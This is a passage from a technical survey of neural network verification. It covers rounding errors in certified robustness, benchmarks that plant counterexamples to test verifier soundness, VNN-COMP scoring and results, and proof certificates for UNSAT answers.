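Accounting for rounding errors means that the method certifies fewer inputs. The table shows the share of test inputs that it certifies, with exact arithmetic as the upper limit. "With measurements" means that the developer also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and uses the observed differences to tighten the error terms.

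| Task | Exact arithmetic | Allowing for 32-bit rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Pictures of clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR10) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| Particle physics data | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

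The loss is largest for the photographs because they have more input values and their rounding errors are larger relative to the small radius that the certificate covers. Network size does not explain the difference, since the network for 62 characters has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.2 percentage points.

Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. It certified nothing at the standard radii for the altered networks, which is a safe answer. The rounding allowance eliminated no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but the method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

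Murray's method certified each input in at most about 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after between five seconds and just over three minutes of preparation per network. ERAN's fast graphics-card method took 92 milliseconds or more. Its analysis for 32-bit networks verified almost no images on four of five networks, even though ERAN was checking a smaller region around each image. Murray's method is faster, but it is incomplete and does not look for counterexamples.

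The guarantee depends on the device following the standard rounding rules. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, replaces extremely small 32-bit results with zero, and so ran the networks with separate code. An extension of the theory covers this case, but the theory still does not cover merged operations or special accelerator hardware. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it does not.

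### Verifying the C code

The fourth repair is to verify the program that will run, with its exact order of operations. Software verifiers, which check C programs against stated conditions, can reproduce floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. Manino and colleagues built a benchmark for these verifiers, NeuroCodeBench 2.0. It contains 912 programs with known correct answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 weights.

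Rounding can make even a single function violate properties that hold in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign divides x by |x| + 1, and its output should never decrease as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. Manino and colleagues tested every 32-bit input and found that 29 of 115 textbook properties of mathematical and activation functions fail in 32-bit arithmetic.

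Eight verifiers each had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, a verifier gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. Half of the verifiers gave no wrong answers, partly because some of them gave almost no answers.

| Tool | Correct | False alarms | Wrongly declared safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
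| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the errors were false alarms, which waste time but can be checked by running the program. PeSCo's ten errors are more serious, and all of them were on the networks that encode SAT problems, where a counterexample is a single point. Manino and colleagues do not trace the cause.

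Some false alarms occur because verifiers lack information about functions such as the exponential, which C leaves to an external library. When Manino and colleagues added the source code of one such library, almost all the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka on the affected programs disappeared. Other tools did worse because they had more code to analyse.

Size is the greater obstacle. The tools solved 42% of the programs that contain one layer of at most ten values, 3% of those that contain control networks with 64 to 256 neurons per layer, and none of those with networks that estimate probability densities. Among the networks that encode SAT problems, ESBMC solved only those with five or eight input variables.

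The version of ESBMC for the 2023 software verification competition gave hundreds of wrong answers because of an error in an unrelated part of the tool, which nobody had noticed until the first edition of the benchmark appeared. The 2025 version solved 231 programs and got ten wrong. The 2026 version gave no wrong answers but solved only 114.

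## Testing the verifiers: planted counterexamples, competition results and proof certificates

A false "verified" comes to light only when somebody finds a counterexample, so a faulty verifier can look like the best one on the hardest questions. This happened in 2023 at VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, on a set of questions about vision transformers, which process images with attention layers. No participant found a counterexample to any of the properties, and Marabou reported all of them as proved. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that this 100% score later turned out to be unsound because of problems in Marabou's use of an external solver. The paper introduces a benchmark of questions on which "verified" is known to be wrong.

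### Hiding a counterexample in a network

SoundnessBench consists of 26 small networks that assign one of two labels to random inputs. An input is a list of ten numbers or a 5 by 5 image, and each network has 20 inputs to check. For ten of them, Zhou and colleagues chose a second point inside the allowed region and trained the network to mislabel it. Each of its values differs from the original by at least 98% of the permitted change ε, so the point lies close to a corner of the region. The other ten inputs have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every property fails.

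The planted points also have to be hard to find. Most verifiers begin with a quick attack, and if it finds a counterexample, the run ends before any proof starts. The network must therefore mislabel one point and label everything around it correctly, and these two goals conflict. Zhou and colleagues made training easier by requiring the wrong label to lead by only 0.01, since a larger lead helped attacks find the point. They also trained the network on the 300 most recent attack attempts for each input. When they used only the newest attempt, no counterexample stayed hidden.

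After training, they ran much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the planted points that survived, which were 206 of the original 260. On two networks where they measured this distance, the planted points lay on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from a correctly labelled input, although ε was 0.5 and 0.2 respectively.

Each verifier then had 100 seconds per question. The table counts the false proofs.

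| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 | two with average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 of 206 | the same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 | the same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 of 206 | the same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | two transformers and one with tanh activations |
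| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | none |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. An average pooling layer replaces each small block of values with its average, then moves on to the next block. Both tools compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the step between blocks always equals the width of a block. When it did not, the library silently returned wrong bounds. Comparing the two tools would not have exposed the error, since they agreed with each other. The library's developers have since fixed it. Marabou's developers suspect the tool's interaction with the quadratic programming part of Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

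A count of zero false proofs in the table is weak evidence of soundness, because a verifier that runs out of time cannot give a false proof. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou also proved none of the ordinary properties of the average pooling networks.

### How wrong a bound must be before the test notices

Zhou and colleagues also deliberately introduced faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One fault moved the bounds of the allowed input region, and of every intermediate neuron, part of the way towards their values for the unchanged input. For example, if a neuron has the value 1 on that input and a proved range of −1 to 3, a shrink factor of 0.25 gives a range of −0.5 to 2.5, which is assumed rather than proved.

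On the four networks tested, the first false proof appeared only when the bounds were scaled by a factor between 0.26 and 0.50, so a verifier whose bounds were 20% too tight would have passed the test.

The planted counterexamples had dropped out of the search long before that, because each lies within 2% of the edge of the region and a factor of 0.03 already excludes it. But the remaining bounds were still too loose for the verifier to finish a proof in 100 seconds, so it gave no verdict. The benchmark can thus expose a bad bound only in a verifier strong enough to complete a proof with it. The other fault discarded a random share of the subproblems during branch and bound and went unnoticed until the share reached 38% to 45%.

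*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) instead uses instances known to be robust, so a verifier's failure to prove robustness shows a weakness in the verifier.

### Questions made from logic formulas

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark also has known answers. As *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes, it starts from 100 random formulas with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables and up to five clauses per variable. Half of the formulas have a solution. Each formula becomes a ReLU network with one hidden layer and inputs between 0 and 1. If the inputs are exact 0s and 1s, the first output reaches 1 only when every clause is true. The second output is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. Two neurons per input are enough for this, since

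ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. A counterexample to the network's property is then the same thing as a solution of the formula.

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck and Bright answered all 100 questions correctly. PyRAT proved 39 of the 50 true properties and made no errors. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline tool, gave 14 wrong answers.

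A verifier can score perfectly here even if its proof search is faulty, because an attack may find the counterexample first. When Tsao and Talbot switched off the attacks, α,β-CROWN returned UNSAT for some of these networks even though they have counterexamples.

### The price of a wrong answer

The competition gives 10 points for a right answer, none for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer. A tool that is right with probability p expects to gain

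10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150

points by answering. This is positive only if p is above 93.75%.

In 2026, two verifiers fell on either side of that threshold on safeNLP, a set of 1,080 questions about sentence classifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists 841 right and 54 wrong answers for nnenum, so 94.0% of its answers were right, and it scored 310 points. NeuralSAT gave more right answers, 963, but also 86 wrong ones. With 91.8% of its answers right, it scored −3,270 points, which the organisers count as 0 for the set. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" wherever it was wrong in the whole competition, it would have taken third place from PyRAT.

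In most cases, however, the organisers do not know the true answer. When two tools disagree, the tool reporting a violation must supply a valid counterexample; otherwise "verified" counts as correct. Guessing "verified" therefore raises a tool's expected score whenever the chance that another tool refutes it is below 6.25%, even if the property is almost certainly false.

SobolBox is a real example of the search-only program that Szász and colleagues imagined. It samples inputs, runs an optimiser from the most promising ones to look for the smallest and largest outputs, and reports UNSAT if the outputs it finds obey the rule. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. In 2026 SobolBox received credit for 204 UNSAT answers, and the organisers recorded only two errors. On one set of 60 questions it tied for first place with 59 "verified" answers, none of them proved.

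### Which counterexamples count

In 2025 the competition's organisers found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They published two sets of results. The first counted a counterexample only if it violated the property when the organisers ran it themselves, and the second also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth.

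| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, small tolerance | Credited proofs, no tolerance | Credited proofs, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 810 | 810 |

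The tolerance added 433 wrong answers. All were "verified" answers, since the credited proofs fell by the same number and the credited counterexamples did not change. Some of these proofs may well have been right, because a network whose output comes within a millionth of a limit without crossing it obeys the rule but can count as breaking it under the tolerance. The two columns therefore use slightly different definitions of a violation, and SobolBox's error count depends mostly on which definition one uses.

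For 2026 the organisers rewrote the check. The input must now lie inside the allowed region with no tolerance at all. They run it through the network in one fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software, on a CPU, and compare the output with the rule. Three outcomes are possible:

- If the output breaks the rule exactly, the tool gets 10 points, and any tool that answered "verified" loses 150.
- If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets 10 points, but the counterexample cannot be used against anyone else.
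- Otherwise the counterexample is invalid.

Suppose a rule says that an output must stay below 5, and a tool submits an input as a counterexample for which the reference run gives 4.99995. Both that tool and a rival that answered "verified" earn points. The organisers accept this contradiction because they would otherwise penalise a correct proof for a rounding difference. They also acknowledge that the reference run rounds, so the verdict on a borderline input depends on the software chosen for that run.

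### The 2026 results

Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and the main track had 3,373 questions. The table shows all of the tools except NNV, Bright and n2v, which had no wrong answers.

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
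| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The last column counts both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Without Agate, 180 of about 24,300 answers (0.7%) were wrong, and 140 of those were the safeNLP errors of NeuralSAT and nnenum.

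NeuralSAT's developers had submitted the same code version in 2025, when it gave 5 wrong answers (17 with the tolerance). The increase to 94 must therefore come from something outside that code, such as the questions, the file formats or the check. The stricter rule on inputs is a plausible cause, but the organisers do not explain the increase.

The main track included a version of SoundnessBench with two networks and 60 questions. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on it and α,β-CROWN gave one, although the α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark. The organisers did not yet score against the known answers, so they could detect a false proof only if some tool found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 questions and Vibecheck for 39.

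Developers at Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It finished second without a recorded error, which is good evidence for its quality. As with every other tool, though, the competition detects a false proof only if somebody refutes it.

The transformer questions show how much that limit matters. The set that had produced Marabou's unsound 100% was still in use in 2026, when ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123, and again no tool found a counterexample. ACT may be better at these questions, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the competition cannot check the proofs that only ACT claims, of which there are at most 77. To remedy this, the organisers have a long-term goal of requiring every UNSAT answer to come with a proof that others can check.

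### How a verifier can prove UNSAT

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but an UNSAT answer needs a certificate. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added one to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). It relies mainly on Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear equations has no solution within given bounds, the equations can always be multiplied by fixed numbers and added so that the total cannot be zero within those bounds. The certificate only has to list the multipliers, and anyone can check it by redoing the sum.

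Their example network has two inputs, x₁ from 2 to 3 and x₂ from −1 to 1, and computes four values in turn:

- b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and f₁ = ReLU(b₁)
- b₂ = −2f₁ and f₂ = ReLU(b₂), which is the output

The query looks for an input with an output between 0.25 and 0.5. None exists, because b₁ is at least 1, which makes b₂ at most −2 and the output always 0. Marabou's proof follows its case splits and forms a tree with three ends:

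1. If the first neuron is in its zero phase, b₁ is at most 0. But b₁ = x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
2. If the first neuron is in its linear phase and the second in its zero phase, the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
3. If both are in their linear phase, b₂ is at least 0. Adding the equations with the multipliers −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0 gives −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0, but the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2.

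The checker confirms that the two branches at each split are the two phases of a ReLU in the query, then redoes the arithmetic at each leaf of the proof tree. It needs no division, so it is less prone to rounding errors than the verifier.

Real runs also tighten neuron bounds many thousands of times, and storing a separate proof for each tightening would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep, for each current bound, one list of multipliers that derives it directly from the original bounds. A few steps do not follow from linear equations. For instance, a ReLU's input never exceeds its output, so an upper bound of 5 on the output also holds for the input. The certificate records such a step as a lemma with the rule that justifies it, and the checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

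Isac and colleagues tested certificate production in Marabou on 180 queries about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, of which Marabou answered 113 with UNSAT. Producing certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the query. The checker accepted all but 77 of more than 1.46 million proof-tree leaves, and every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries. cvc5, an SMT solver with exact arithmetic, then proved each of the 77 rejected leaves in under 20 seconds. This confirmed all 113 UNSAT answers, although some of Marabou's original proofs were incorrect.

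Some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds could not yet produce proofs and were switched off for the tests. The 5.7% overhead therefore probably leaves out the speed lost by doing without them.

Certificates can also become very large. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), their size depends heavily on the number of case splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. No format is likely to avoid this in general, because if every true property had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

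### Proofs that do not depend on one verifier

Marabou's first proof checker was part of Marabou. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that a certificate only moves trust from the verifier to the checker, so the checker has to meet a higher standard and ideally be proved correct. A later version of Marabou's checker uses Imandra, a system for proving programs correct. CryptoMiniSat-BNN already has a formally proved checker, though only for one-bit networks.

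*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), by NeuralSAT's developers, defines a format that any branch-and-bound verifier for ReLU networks can write. The proof contains no arithmetic, only the combinations of phases at which the search stopped. In an example with four hidden neurons, it has four entries:

| Entry in the proof | Phase combinations covered |
|---|---|
| Neuron 4 zero | 8 |
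| Neuron 4 linear, neuron 2 zero | 4 |
| Neurons 4 and 2 linear, neuron 1 linear | 2 |
| Neurons 4 and 2 linear, neuron 1 zero | 2 |

Together the entries cover all 16 combinations, so the search skipped none. For each entry, the checker reads the weights from the network file, builds its own integer program with that entry's phases fixed, and uses Gurobi to check whether the program has a solution. If any program does, the checker rejects the proof.

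The checker has about 800 lines of code, against roughly 20,000 for a leading verifier. Its developers adapted two verifiers to write proofs in its format and tested it on 400 questions about 16 networks, the largest with several thousand neurons. It redoes much more of the work than Marabou's checker does, and it relies on Gurobi, whose tolerances have caused errors before.

### What the certificate leaves out

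A certificate proves that a formula has no solution, but not that the formula correctly describes the network. The certificate can therefore be valid even if the formula contains a wrong assumed bound.

The example from Isac and colleagues restricts b₁ to between −0.5 and 0.5 so that every variable has a finite range. But b₁ is x₁ − x₂, which ranges from 1 to 4, so this restriction excludes every input the network can receive. Their proof is still right about the network, because none of its three branches uses the restriction.

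In another query, the solver looks for an input with an output below 0.25. Every allowed input is a solution, since the output is always 0. With the restriction in place, however, the first equation alone gives a contradiction, because b₁ must be at least 1 and at most 0.5. The certificate is a single multiplier, −1, and the sum −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ is at most −2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so it can never be 0. The checker redoes this sum, finds it correct and accepts the proof. The formula is UNSAT, but the conclusion that the output is at least 0.25 is false for every allowed input.

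Marabou's checker compares the certificate with the query, but this cannot catch a bad bound that is already in the query. Marabou also ran a preprocessing step before it started recording the proof, so the certificates did not justify that step. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) closes a related gap for the SMT solver z3. Its verified checker compares each certificate with the input formula, as read by a trusted parser, and so rejects a valid proof of some other formula. The proof still does not cover the program that turned the network into that formula.

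Some certificate designs check more of the verifier's work. In the format from NeuralSAT's developers, the proof contains no neuron bounds and the checker builds the encoding itself. If a verifier missed a counterexample because of a wrong bound, the proof entry covering that counterexample has a solution, which the checker should find. The checker's encoding uses its own bounds on each neuron, though, so those must be right. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production* proposes a certificate in two parts. The first proves the property for a simplified network. The second, which existing proof-producing verifiers lack, proves that the simplified network allows everything the original does, and it would fail if a bound excluded real behaviour.

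Even an ordinary certificate can help, because it lists what the proof used. At the third end of the example, the sum uses only the lower bound of x₁, the upper bound of x₂ and the lower bound of b₂. A reader could collect the bounds used at every end and ask for a justification of only those, much as the guess-and-widen procedure checks whether a guess appears in the unsat core.

Testing the bounds by running the network takes less computation. ACT compares the bounds it computes with the values from sampled runs, and one run outside a bound proves it wrong. In the example, the first run would show that b₁ ≤ 0.5 is wrong. If only rare inputs exceed a bound, no number of samples is guaranteed to find one, and those inputs may be the ones that break the property.
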